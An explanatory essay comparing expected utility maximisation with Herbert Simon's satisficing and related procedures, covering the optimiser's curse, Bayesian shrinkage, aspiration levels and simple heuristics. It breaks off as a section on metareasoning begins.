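# Decision procedures for agents with limited resources and uncertain models, compared with Simon's bounded rationality

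## What maximising expected utility asks of an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The best-known rule is to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option whose outcomes have the highest average value when weighted by their probabilities. Economists have built much of their theory on this rule since 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms, and AI researchers adopted it from economics. Reward and loss functions in machine learning serve the same purpose as utility functions in economics, as Naudé (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*.

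Maximising expected utility requires an agent to have enough computing power to find the best option, a trustworthy model of how its actions lead to outcomes, and a complete account of what it values. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this "global rationality" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity an agent has, and he later named the idea bounded rationality. His own procedure, satisficing, is to search until the agent finds an option that is good enough. Other writers have since proposed that an agent count the computation it uses against the utility it gains, aim at a target, stay near a default way of acting, guard against errors in its model, or keep a few essential quantities within bounds.

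### The formula and its axioms

An option is something the agent can do, and an outcome is one of the things that may result. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. If option a leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(a) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose an agent can either toss a fair coin, winning €20 on heads and losing €10 on tails, or take €4 for certain. The toss gains €5 on average, so an agent that values every euro equally chooses it. Another agent, for whom losing €10 would be a serious harm, assigns a utility of 0 to losing €10, 0.6 to gaining €4 and 1 to gaining €20. For this agent, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so it takes the €4.

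Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed where such numbers can come from. They started from preferences between prospects, a prospect being a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives, the preferences must meet three conditions:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects (completeness), and if it ranks P at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R (transitivity).
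- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if P ranks at least as high as Q, the ranking survives when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.

Any preferences that meet all three can be represented by a utility function, so that the agent prefers P to Q exactly when P has the higher expected utility.

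That result is about how preferences can be represented. The 0.6 in the example means that the agent is indifferent between €4 for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of winning €20 and a 40 percent chance of losing €10. An agent could satisfy the axioms by instinct or by looking up answers in a table, without multiplying probabilities by utilities. The theorem also doesn't help an agent whose preferences are still incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the completeness condition "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", and theorists since Robert Aumann in 1962 have developed versions without it. Some defend the axioms with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent poorer if its preferences violate the axioms, even though it accepts each trade.

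### Enough computation

An agent that has no ready-made ranking of its options has to work one out. Simon's example was chess, where the rules determine every consequence and the goal is clear. The minimax method finds the best move by working back from every possible ending, assuming that each side makes its best reply. Applied in full, it would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Even programs that beat every human player examine only a tiny fraction of those positions.

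In chess, the only problem is the amount of computation required. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who had extended the theory to personal probabilities, pointed out a deeper difficulty, using the example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The theory's postulates require an agent to act on everything that follows logically from what it knows. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the bettor must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

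Suppose the prize for naming the correct digit is €10 and computing it costs €50. Guessing is worth €1 on average and computing loses €40, so the sensible choice is to guess. But that calculation gives each digit a probability of one in ten, which the theory doesn't allow, because logical truths must have probability 1 and logical falsehoods 0. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". The philosopher Ian Hacking, in his reply, called the problem "entirely general".

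The proposed repairs all have flaws. The statistician I. J. Good recast the bet as a guessing game about what an accomplice knows and is holding back. This makes the uncertainty legitimate, but only by making it about the accomplice's knowledge. Others keep the all-knowing reasoner as the ideal and measure how far an agent falls short of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, still lists how to combine logic with probability as an open problem.

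### A trustworthy model

The probabilities in the formula come from a model, and an agent can be uncertain about the model's parameters or its structure. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, works through the example of a charity evaluator who compares programmes by the lives they save per million dollars. She assumes that the errors in her estimates follow a bell curve and are independent across programmes. She faces parameter uncertainty if this form is right but she cannot tell whether the typical error is 50 lives or 200. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, which she would have if several estimates might rely on the same faulty survey, since that would make their errors dependent.

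An agent that maximises expected utility can handle an unknown number well by giving each possible value a probability, averaging over the values, and updating the probabilities as evidence comes in. It can treat rival model forms the same way, but only the forms it has thought of. Bayesian updating redistributes probability among the hypotheses the agent is considering, so if the true one is missing, more evidence can make the agent confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits the evidence best.

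For Demski and Garrabrant, this is the normal condition of any agent that lives inside its environment, because the agent is smaller than the environment and cannot store an exact description of it. They contrast such agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment. No computer can run AIXI, so an agent that used this approach to try to meet the demand for a correct model could not meet the demand on computation.

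### A complete objective

An agent that computes and predicts perfectly could still choose badly because its utility function leaves something out. Naudé notes that the textbook formula tacitly assumes that all the consequences fall on the chooser. His corrected goal is to maximise the expected value of U − C, where C is the cost to others. For example, a factory owner might have two production methods. The first earns her 10 units and costs the neighbours 6, while the second earns her 8 and costs them 1. The first method is better by her own utility, but the second is better once the neighbours' costs are subtracted, by 7 to 4.

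Subtracting C is easy, but knowing what to include in it is hard, and an agent cannot correct for something nobody has noticed. In other cases, people know everything they care about but not how much weight to give each thing. Machine-learning engineers, for example, may want a classifier that is fast and accurate and raises few false alarms, but have no sound way to combine these into one score. Until somebody supplies the weights, the agent has no single quantity to maximise.

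### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated utility tends to turn small errors in the estimates into larger disappointments. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Let n options all have a true value of zero. The agent estimates each one, with independent errors drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate taken alone is unbiased. But the agent takes the option with the highest estimate, and here that is simply the option with the largest error. The average size of the largest of n errors is

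E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. One error lands at x, the other n − 1 land below it, and any of the n can be the one on top. The mathematician John D. Cook gives code for evaluating the integral. For 10 options the winner looks better than it is by 1.54 standard deviations on average, for 100 by 2.51 and for 1,000 by 3.24. A shortcut from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which comes within about 0.01 of all three.

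Comparing more options therefore makes the error larger, because each extra option is another chance of a big overestimate. The error grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) for n options, but without limit. In this case, an agent that compares a thousand options gets the same true value of zero as one that compares ten, but its forecast is much more optimistic.

Options usually differ in true value, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation in their original paper, give figures for three options. The average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33 to 92 percent. The original paper had put the middle figure at 0.22, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than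 first reported.

An inflated forecast is a different fault from a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimiser in his version of the problem decides well but expects too much. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the distinction exact for experiments that compare several treatments. The winner's estimate exceeds its own true value by the amount it exceeds the best treatment's true value, plus the regret, which is what the experimenter loses by not picking the best treatment. In their simulations, picking the treatment with the highest raw estimate kept regret low, even where that estimate was a poor forecast.

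That reassurance no longer holds when some estimates are much noisier than others. In one of titotal's simulations, 15 "grounded" programmes had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives and 15 "speculative" ones had errors four times as large, while the true effects of both groups came from the same distribution. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and in most runs it was the wrong pick. Choosing only among the grounded programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

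The curse also affects comparisons of AI systems. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested one small language model in eight set-ups that differed in prompting and sampling, using questions from the academic benchmark MMLU-Pro. When each set-up answered a different eight of 64 questions, the winning score overstated the true accuracy of the best set-up by 18.9 percentage points on average. When all eight set-ups answered the same 64 questions, the average was 3.1 points. Each score then rested on more questions, and an easy batch raised all the scores together.

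### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The estimates are unbiased for an agent that knows the true values, but at the moment of choice the agent knows the estimates and wants the true values. It should therefore start from a prior, a distribution describing how good such options tend to be, and pull each estimate towards the prior's mean:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = t² / (t² + s²)

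Here t is the spread of the true values and s is the spread of the errors. With t = 100 lives and s = 50, the weight w is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 if the prior mean is zero. For the speculative programmes, s is 200 and w falls to 0.2, so the same estimate becomes 50. When titotal applied these weights, the simulated evaluator chose a grounded programme 90 percent of the time and made the right choice between the two groups in about 75 percent of runs, up from about 30 percent. If all the options have the same true value, t is zero, every estimate becomes the prior mean, and the curse disappears.

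All of this depends on t and s, which the evaluator can't observe. She sees only estimates, which mix real differences with errors. If she thinks the errors in the speculative estimates have a spread of 50 when it is really 200, she will report 200 lives where she should report 50. If errors are correlated or distributions are long-tailed, the formula itself is wrong. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, who work on product experiments at Meta, prove in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that selection requires no further correction if the true effects and the data come jointly from the assumed model. They also show that with a single shared prior, the formula subtracts more from larger estimates, even the rare ones that really are exceptional. Their method reduces the shrinkage for extreme estimates.

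The blogger lukeprog (2011) called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, but a reader objected that the adjusted figures are just new estimates with the same problem. The objection fails if the prior is correct but has merit if the prior is a guess, so the agent still needs a trustworthy model.

### Standard and procedure

These difficulties don't show that expected utility is the wrong measure of a good choice, because a standard for judging choices need not also be a procedure for making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum but are no guide to teaching children to add. Similarly, the best option may be the one with the highest expected utility on the agent's evidence, even if the agent chooses it by habit or rule of thumb.

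The optimiser's curse shows that a procedure can resemble expected utility maximisation and still violate it as a standard. Estimating every option and taking the highest estimate violates the standard when the estimates have unequal errors, because a raw estimate is not the expected value given the evidence. Simon and Good both kept expected utility as the standard in their early work and objected to the effort of using it as a procedure. Savage's example of betting on a digit of π is a problem for the standard itself, because it implies that the bettor is irrational not to compute the digit, even though declining to do so is sensible. A proposed alternative may therefore be an easier way to approach the old standard or a replacement for it, and the evidence needed to support it depends on which it is.

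The word "stability" has two meanings in this field. One is viability, which concerns the agent's state. For example, a robot is viable if it can keep its battery charge above a minimum indefinitely. The other is reflective stability, which an agent has if its own standards give it no reason to replace its decision procedure. Demski and Garrabrant raise a related worry that agents able to rewrite themselves might change their original goals in the process.

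An agent can have either property without the other. Suppose a gambler values every euro equally and can bet any part of his money ten times in a row. Each bet doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, about 6.2 times his starting sum, so he has no reason to change his rule, even though he goes broke more than 99 times in 100. The robot, by contrast, might keep its battery charged forever with a clumsy rule that it would exchange for a better one at the first opportunity.

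## Simon's procedure: search until an option is good enough

Simon set out his alternative to maximising in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He based the model on everyday observation and his own analysis of two chess positions. He ran no formal experiments for it, and he left open how often people choose this way. He introduced the word "satisfice" a year later, in a paper about an animal looking for food.

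### A rule without probabilities

The model starts from the same elements as expected utility theory. An agent considers some or all of the alternatives open to it. Each alternative a has a set of possible outcomes, Sₐ, and a payoff function V gives every outcome s a value. To maximise expected utility, the agent would also need a probability for each outcome in Sₐ.

Simon dropped the probabilities and let V take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The aspiration level is the boundary between the two. The agent then chooses in two steps:

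1. Pick out a set S′ of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. Search for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie in S′, so that V(s) = 1 for every s in Sₐ.

An agent that examines its alternatives one at a time takes the first that passes.

Suppose a traveller must reach an airport within 90 minutes. A taxi takes 40 minutes on a clear road and two hours if there has been an accident. The train takes between 60 and 75 minutes. The taxi fails the test because one of its possible outcomes is unsatisfactory. The train passes, so she takes it without asking how often accidents happen or whether a coach would be quicker. If she were maximising expected utility and valued every minute saved, the accident rate would matter, and at one accident in 10,000 journeys she might well take the taxi.

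When payoffs can take only two values, Simon's rule picks out the same alternatives as the max-min rule, which chooses the alternative whose worst outcome is best. But a satisficer stops searching as soon as it finds an acceptable alternative.

The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't use probabilities, but this also makes it very strict. If the traveller counts a breakdown as a possible outcome, the train also fails the test. Simon said that the rule guarantees neither that a satisfactory alternative exists nor that there is only one. In practice, the traveller will probably leave breakdowns off her list because they are rare, so she makes a rough judgement of probability when she decides what counts as possible.

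Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, written for the RAND Corporation, contains two less strict rules that he left out of the published version. Under the first, the agent accepts an alternative if its expected payoff is at least k. Under the second, the agent accepts an alternative if the probability of a payoff below k is at most some small number ε. With ε at one in a hundred, the traveller could list breakdowns as a possible outcome and still take the train, but she would need to know roughly how often trains break down, which the published rule doesn't require.

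### What the rule saves

The agent also uses the rule to decide which information to gather. It starts with a rough idea of where each alternative might lead, picks some outcomes it would find satisfactory, and investigates only the alternatives that could produce them. Once it finds an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, it has no reason to look further, because no alternative can score higher than 1 with a two-valued payoff.

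Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way. On the 20th move, White looks for a line of play that ends in a clearly won position and then checks Black's possible replies. If Black can escape, White drops the move and tries another. Simon tested this on two middle-game positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, or roughly 32 choices per turn. By searching only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each case.

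This was a rough estimate from two positions. Simon pointed out that it also depends on a good share of won chess positions being recognisably won. A player who stops early can misjudge the position where a line ends. In Simon's 1953 draft, the defender's best hope is to find lines the attacker has analysed wrongly, or to start a counter-attack on a part of the board the attacker has ignored.

Research on chess players later gave the estimate some support. Simon reported in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving, and that they stop when a move meets their aspirations for the position. He also wrote that any strong club player was better than the best chess program at the time. Programs have since overtaken human players, mostly by examining far more positions than a person can. A search of 100 branches therefore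 suits a human's computing capacity, and an agent with more capacity can do better by searching longer.

Simon's second comparison was with linear programming, a method for planning under constraints such as a maximum workforce and a fixed supply of steel. A feasible plan meets every constraint, and an optimal plan is the feasible plan with the highest payoff. A planner who wants only a payoff of at least k can add that requirement to the constraints and stop at any plan that meets them all.

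Satisficing saves a lot of work only when the aspiration level, k, leaves plenty of acceptable options. In the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, it is easy to find a route shorter than some generous limit. But if the limit is very close to the length of the shortest route, finding a route that meets it can be about as hard as finding the shortest one.

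### Selling a house

Simon's main example is a man selling a house, who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. He can't compare all the offers and pick the highest, so he needs a minimum price he will accept.

In an appendix, Simon works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probability of every offer on every future day. The seller should accept an offer if it exceeds the average price he can expect if he refuses it and chooses well from then on. If he must sell by a certain day, he can find the acceptance price for each day by working backwards from that day.

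Suppose he has three days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000. On the third day he must take whatever comes, which is worth $16,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore hold out for more than $16,000, and an offer of exactly that makes no difference. His prospects at the start of the second day are (20,000 + 16,000 + 16,000)/3, or about $17,333, and this is his acceptance price on the first day. Three ways of selling then give these results:

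| Seller's rule | Average sale price |
|---|---|
| Take the first offer | $16,000 |
| Ask for at least $15,000 on the first two days, then take anything | $17,778 |
| Calculate the best acceptance price for each day | $18,222 |

The simple seller gets four-fifths of the gain possible with the calculation. He is also somewhat lucky, since asking for at least $11,000 would have been the same as taking the first offer.

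The calculation requires almost complete knowledge of future offers, which real sellers lack. Simon expected them to settle for "a more bumbling kind of rationality". They start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until somebody meets it, without calculating probabilities. When search costs are also known, this becomes an optimal stopping problem, which belongs with the question of how much to compute.

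### Several goals at once

A job has a salary, a location and a certain amount of prestige, and many people could not say how much salary would make up for a worse location. Expected utility theory needs that exchange rate because it ranks all outcomes on one scale. Simon's procedure can do without it. The agent sets an aspiration level kᵢ for each component of the payoff and accepts an outcome if

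Vᵢ(s) ≥ kᵢ for every component i

As before, an alternative passes only if all its possible outcomes do. Someone might look for a job that pays at least €40,000 and is no more than 45 minutes from home. The engineer who wants a fast and accurate classifier can look for one that is right at least 95 percent of the time and answers within ten milliseconds.

Simon applied the same rule to groups by treating each member's payoff as a separate component. The group looks for an option every member can accept, so nobody has to decide how much one member's gain counts against another's loss.

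With separate thresholds, however, a surplus on one component can't make up for a shortfall on another. The job-seeker would turn down €90,000 for a job 50 minutes away and accept €40,000 for one 45 minutes away. If she regrets that, she does have some idea of the exchange rate between pay and commuting time, which the two thresholds leave out.

### How aspirations rise and fall

A fixed aspiration level can be so high that no alternative passes or so low that they all do. Simon proposed that the level changes with experience. Over a series of choices, it rises when the agent finds satisfactory alternatives easily, until few pass, and falls when the agent has trouble finding them, until at least one does.

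He called this "a vague principle" and gave no formula. A simple version, which later models of learning have used, moves the aspiration level a fraction λ of the way towards each new result r:

new k = k + λ(r − k)

If λ is a quarter, a seller who starts at $20,000 and receives offers of $16,000, $14,000 and $17,000 lowers his price to $19,000, then to $17,750, then to about $17,560. If the next offer is $18,000, he accepts it. He uses no probabilities, but he has to choose a starting price and a value for λ. With a large λ, he would have accepted an offer sooner.

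An agent can look for more alternatives instead of lowering its aspirations. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on this. He noticed the behavior when he gave students and friends a problem by the economist Franco Modigliani about a hot-dog stand. One choice in the problem led to either a large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to choose from the list he gave them and tried to invent options that depended less on the uncertain event. A theory that takes the list of options as given does not allow for that response, though it is often the sensible one.

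The economist Reinhard Selten turned aspiration adjustment into a definite procedure, first with Heinz Sauermann in 1962 and then in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1998). His agent has several goals that it can't convert into one another, and each has a scale of possible aspiration levels. The agent ranks the goals by urgency and chooses one whose level it will lower first if it can't meet all its current levels. If it can meet them all, it raises the level of one goal by one step, choosing the most urgent goal whose level can rise without making the whole set unattainable. It stops when no further step up is possible. The agent doesn't need a common scale for its goals, but it must know which combinations of levels are attainable.

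### An animal in a maze

In his second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how little an animal needs in order to choose well enough to survive. He imagined one that needs only food and lives in a maze of branching paths. Each junction has d paths leading onward. A fraction p of the junctions, scattered at random, have food. The animal can see v junctions ahead, and after a meal it can make H moves before it starves. It wanders at random until it sees food, goes straight to it, eats, and rests if it has time to spare.

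Each move brings dᵛ new junctions into view. The animal must spot food while it still has v moves left to reach it, so it can explore for H − v moves and inspect (H − v)dᵛ junctions. It starves only if all of those are empty. Its chance of surviving from one meal to the next is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^[(H − v)dᵛ]

Suppose one junction in 1,000 has food, five paths lead on from each junction, and the animal sees three junctions ahead and can make 53 moves between meals. It can then inspect 50 × 125 = 6,250 junctions, and P, its chance of finding food in time, is 99.8 percent. If it sees only two junctions ahead, it can inspect 51 × 25 = 1,275, and P falls to 72 percent. Doubling its moves to 106 then raises P only to 93 percent. Seeing one junction further helps more because it multiplies the number of junctions the animal can inspect by about five, while doubling its moves only roughly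 doubles that number.

With a 99.8 percent chance of surviving to each meal, the animal would have only an 82 percent chance of getting through 100 meals. If it can go 100 moves without food and see three moves ahead, its risk of starving falls to about five in a million per meal. A cleverer search could then hardly improve its chance of surviving.

Simon concluded that such an animal needs no utility function. All meals are alike, and it gains nothing from food beyond what it can store, so it has no reason to compare one heap of food with another. The same holds if it also needs water. It keeps a separate store for each need and looks for whichever is running low. As long as it has time to meet both needs, it never has to decide how much water a meal is worth. In control theory, keeping both stores from running out is a viability problem.

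This depends on food and water being plentiful. If they became so scarce that the animal could not find enough of both, it would have to weigh the risk of starvation against the risk of dying of thirst, and a rule that treats the two needs separately would not help it do that. The formula also assumes that food is spread at random and that no other animal takes it first.

Simon also wrote a short story based on the model, which the blog Club Troppo posted in 2020 as *A short story by Herbert Simon*. Its character Hugo lives among rooms joined by glass doors and can see through five or six of them at a time. When he is hungry, he looks through each door for a dining table, and if he sees none, he walks on a little and looks again. He usually finds one within an hour or two.

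In *Simon's Models of My Life*, Collins quotes a passage from Simon's autobiography that links the model to evolution. Simon wrote that natural selection predicts only that survivors will be "fit enough, that is, fitter than their losing competitors". Because survivors must be fitter than their competitors, competition can raise the level that counts as good enough, in some cases until it is close to the best that any animal can do. For example, an animal that sees three junctions ahead may no longer see far enough if a rival sees four and eats the food first.

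### Substantive and procedural rationality

By 1976 Simon was stating his disagreement with other economists more generally, using a distinction between substantive and procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals within the limits of the situation, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

Simon illustrates the difference between substantive and procedural rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. Once the prices and requirements are fixed, there is one substantively rational diet, however the shopper arrives at it. A student of procedural rationality would ask how the shopper could find it and how much work that would take. In the travelling salesman problem, a shortest route exists, but nobody can compute it if there are enough cities. Simon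 argued that prescribing a solution is pointless if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of effort. A theory of rationality for such problems has to be about good search methods.

For Savage's bettor, naming the correct digit of π would be substantively rational, while guessing is procedurally rational.

Simon described two ways of coping when the best solution is out of reach. One is to simplify the model until the agent can find its optimum. He had done this with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, for factories that had to decide how much to produce each month. They assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve, which shortened the calculation and let managers forecast only average demand. They didn't believe real costs followed the curve exactly, but they expected the model's best decision to be good in the factory, though not necessarily the best. The other is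 to keep a more detailed model and look for a satisfactory solution to it.

Simon counted both as satisficing. He accepted that either could be described as optimisation, by weighing further computation against its benefit and finding the best point to stop. But he thought the important change would remain, because the theorist would still be designing a workable procedure instead of describing an ideal result, as the older theory had.

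The same paper summarises experiments on how people choose. In one, subjects had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70 percent were X. The best strategy is to always predict X, which is right 70 percent of the time. Most people looked for patterns and predicted X about 70 percent of the time, so they were right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Such results show that people don't maximise expected utility even in simple tasks. They don't show that the methods people use instead work well, and in this experiment those methods did worse than always predicting X.

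### Simple rules when data are scarce

Simon defended simple rules mainly because an agent can use them when it can't compute the best option. Later research found that a simple rule can also give better results than an elaborate one, even when the agent has unlimited computation.

The explanation lies in how prediction errors arise. Imagine that a forecaster applies the same method to many different samples of data. The average squared error of the forecasts splits into three parts:

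expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the truth. Variance measures how much forecasts change from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method can have little bias, but its variance is high because it fits the random variation in each sample. A rule that ignores most of the data has low variance but may have a large bias. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this tradeoff to explain why people's rules of thumb often predict well.

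Suppose an investor wants to know the average monthly return of a share whose returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With ten years of data, the average she calculates has a typical error of 5/√120, or 0.46 points a month. She could instead assume that every share earns the same return, say 0.8 percent. That guess has no variance, and it is typically more accurate than her calculation for any share whose true average lies within 0.46 points of it, a wide range equivalent to about 5.5 points a year. To cut her error to 0.1 points, she would need 2,500 months of data, or more than 200 years.

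Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested this on real investments in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). Their simple rule, called 1/N, divides the money equally among N assets and uses no data. They compared it with 14 models that calculate each asset's share from past returns, including several designed to reduce estimation error. On seven sets of monthly returns, they fitted each model to a moving window of data, typically the previous 120 months, and recorded how its portfolio did the following month.

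DeMiguel and colleagues found that none of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N, which gives every asset equal weight. One measure they used was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation. For a set of American industry sectors, the standard optimised portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when they calculated the weights with hindsight, but only 0.08 when they used past data alone. 1/N had a ratio of 0.19. With 25 assets, the standard model has to estimate 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances. Using figures typical of the American stock market, they estimated that it would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

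Other researchers have argued that the test put optimisation at a disadvantage. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), blamed the short moving windows. When they estimated returns from longer records, or assumed plausible values, the optimised portfolios usually did better than equal weights. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek, in *It's All in the Timing* (2012), found that the test's design made the models target very high returns, which magnified estimation errors. Less aggressive strategies, which shifted money according to recent volatility, beat equal weights even after trading costs. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou, in *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011), combined equal weights with optimised ones, and the mix often did better than either alone.

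The original claim holds only in a narrower form. Optimising with estimates from a short record is often worse than ignoring the record, but a method that allows for the error in its estimates can do better than both, much as shrinking estimates towards a prior reduces the optimiser's curse. The 1/N rule is not satisficing, since it has no aspiration level and involves no search. The portfolio study therefore supports Simon's general view that a limited agent may do well to ignore information, but it provides little evidence about stopping at the first acceptable option.

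Results are similar for choices between two objects. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared two methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Take-the-best goes through the clues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that differs between the two objects. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weighs all the clues together. Regression was more accurate on the data used for fitting, at 77 percent correct to 75, but take-the-best was more accurate on new data, at 71 percent to 68.

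In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love accept that such rules can beat regression but dispute the reason. They proved that a Bayesian method becomes take-the-best or a similar rule when its prior is infinitely strong, while ordinary regression has no prior. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did best, so giving some information less weight was better than ignoring it. However, an agent with little data and time may have no good way to find the right strength for its prior, in which case a rule that needs no tuning remains attractive.

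### Fitting the rule to its environment

A simple rule does well when the assumption built into it is roughly true. Dividing money equally among assets, for example, works well when the assets are similar. Many of the assets in the study by DeMiguel and colleagues were themselves broad portfolios, so no single one could cause a large loss. An investor choosing ten individual companies, one of which is about to go bankrupt, would do better to check their accounts than to divide her savings equally among them.

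Gigerenzer and his colleagues call this fit between a rule and its surroundings ecological rationality. The idea goes back to Simon's 1956 maze, where an animal that wanders at random survives if food is plentiful but starves if it is rare. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the 1956 search, illustrates how much vision and fairly direct movement matter when resources are scarce. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon describes an ant whose winding path across a beach might look like the work of a complicated mind. The ant is only heading home and going around obstacles, so most of the path's complexity comes from the beach.

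So nobody can call a rule of thumb rational or irrational without describing where the agent will use it. The agent also has to decide when to use one. *Satisficing Revisited* (Goodrich, Stirling and Boer, 1999) argues that simple rules and complex methods are both skills that suit some circumstances and not others, and that choosing between them has its own benefits and drawbacks. An agent that has always lived in one kind of environment can rely on the method that evolution or habit has given it. In a new environment it has no such help, and it may not notice that its old rule has stopped working. This is a case of structural uncertainty, which satisficing doesn't remove.

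### Is good enough really good enough?

The most obvious objection to satisficing is that it ignores differences above the aspiration level. Simon raised it himself. $16,000 and $25,000 are both very satisfactory prices for the house, but surely a rational seller prefers $25,000. His first answer was that the seller rarely has both offers at once, and usually must decide whether to accept one or wait for another that may never come. If several offers arrive on the same day, the seller in Simon's model takes the highest, provided it meets his price.

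His second answer was that a two-valued payoff can be a fair approximation to a more detailed one. If utility rises steeply up to some point and then levels off, treating everything beyond that point as equal loses little. This is true of the animal with a full stomach but much less convincing for money, since most sellers could make good use of another $9,000.

Neither answer defends an agent who has two offers at once and knowingly takes the worse one. The philosopher Michael Slote argued in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that even this can be reasonable for someone content with enough. Philip Pettit, responding to Slote's earlier work, had already objected that such a person has a reason to take the better option and none to take the worse. Simon didn't need to settle this dispute, because his procedure is for agents who don't yet know what else they could have.

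Another complaint is that satisficing ignores goods that the agent's aspirations leave out. In the factory example, the owner earns 10 units from the harmful method and her neighbours lose 6, while with the cleaner method she earns 8 and they lose 1. If she satisfices with an aspiration level of 8, both methods pass, and she will take whichever she examines first. She may therefore still choose the harmful method, though she would be certain to choose it if she maximised her own income. If she also required that the neighbours lose no more than 2, only the cleaner method would pass, but she must know about the harm before she can add that requirement. Simon noted that agents discover some of their values only by experience, since an animal "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Such experience helps an agent learn what it values for itself, but does little to alert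 it to harm that falls on others.

Critics also ask what justifies the aspiration level, since an arbitrary level makes the choice that depends on it arbitrary too. Simon replied that experience moves the level towards what the environment can provide. This works if the options the agent has seen are representative of its environment. A job-seeker who has met only bad employers will lower her aspirations and accept a bad job, even though she could have found a better one in a nearby town.

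An agent could instead calculate the best aspiration level, as in the appendix on the house sale, but then it needs the information it was trying to do without. Simon, who was aware of this, wrote that if the agent could measure both its payoffs and the cost of finding alternatives in money or utility, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence and call one agent more rational than another for searching longer. His central argument was that agents generally don't know these costs. He also allowed that an agent may have a hierarchy of procedures, in which a higher one adjusts the aspiration level that a lower one uses, and that comparing two procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

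## Deciding how much to compute

Simon's agent stops searching when an option meets its aspiration level, but his theory leaves open where that level should be. One answer is to run a calculation only if the expected improvement in the agent's choice is worth more than the time or energy the calculation uses. In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program this way. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory of metareasoning, which means deciding which computations to run and when to stop and act.

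### The value of a computation

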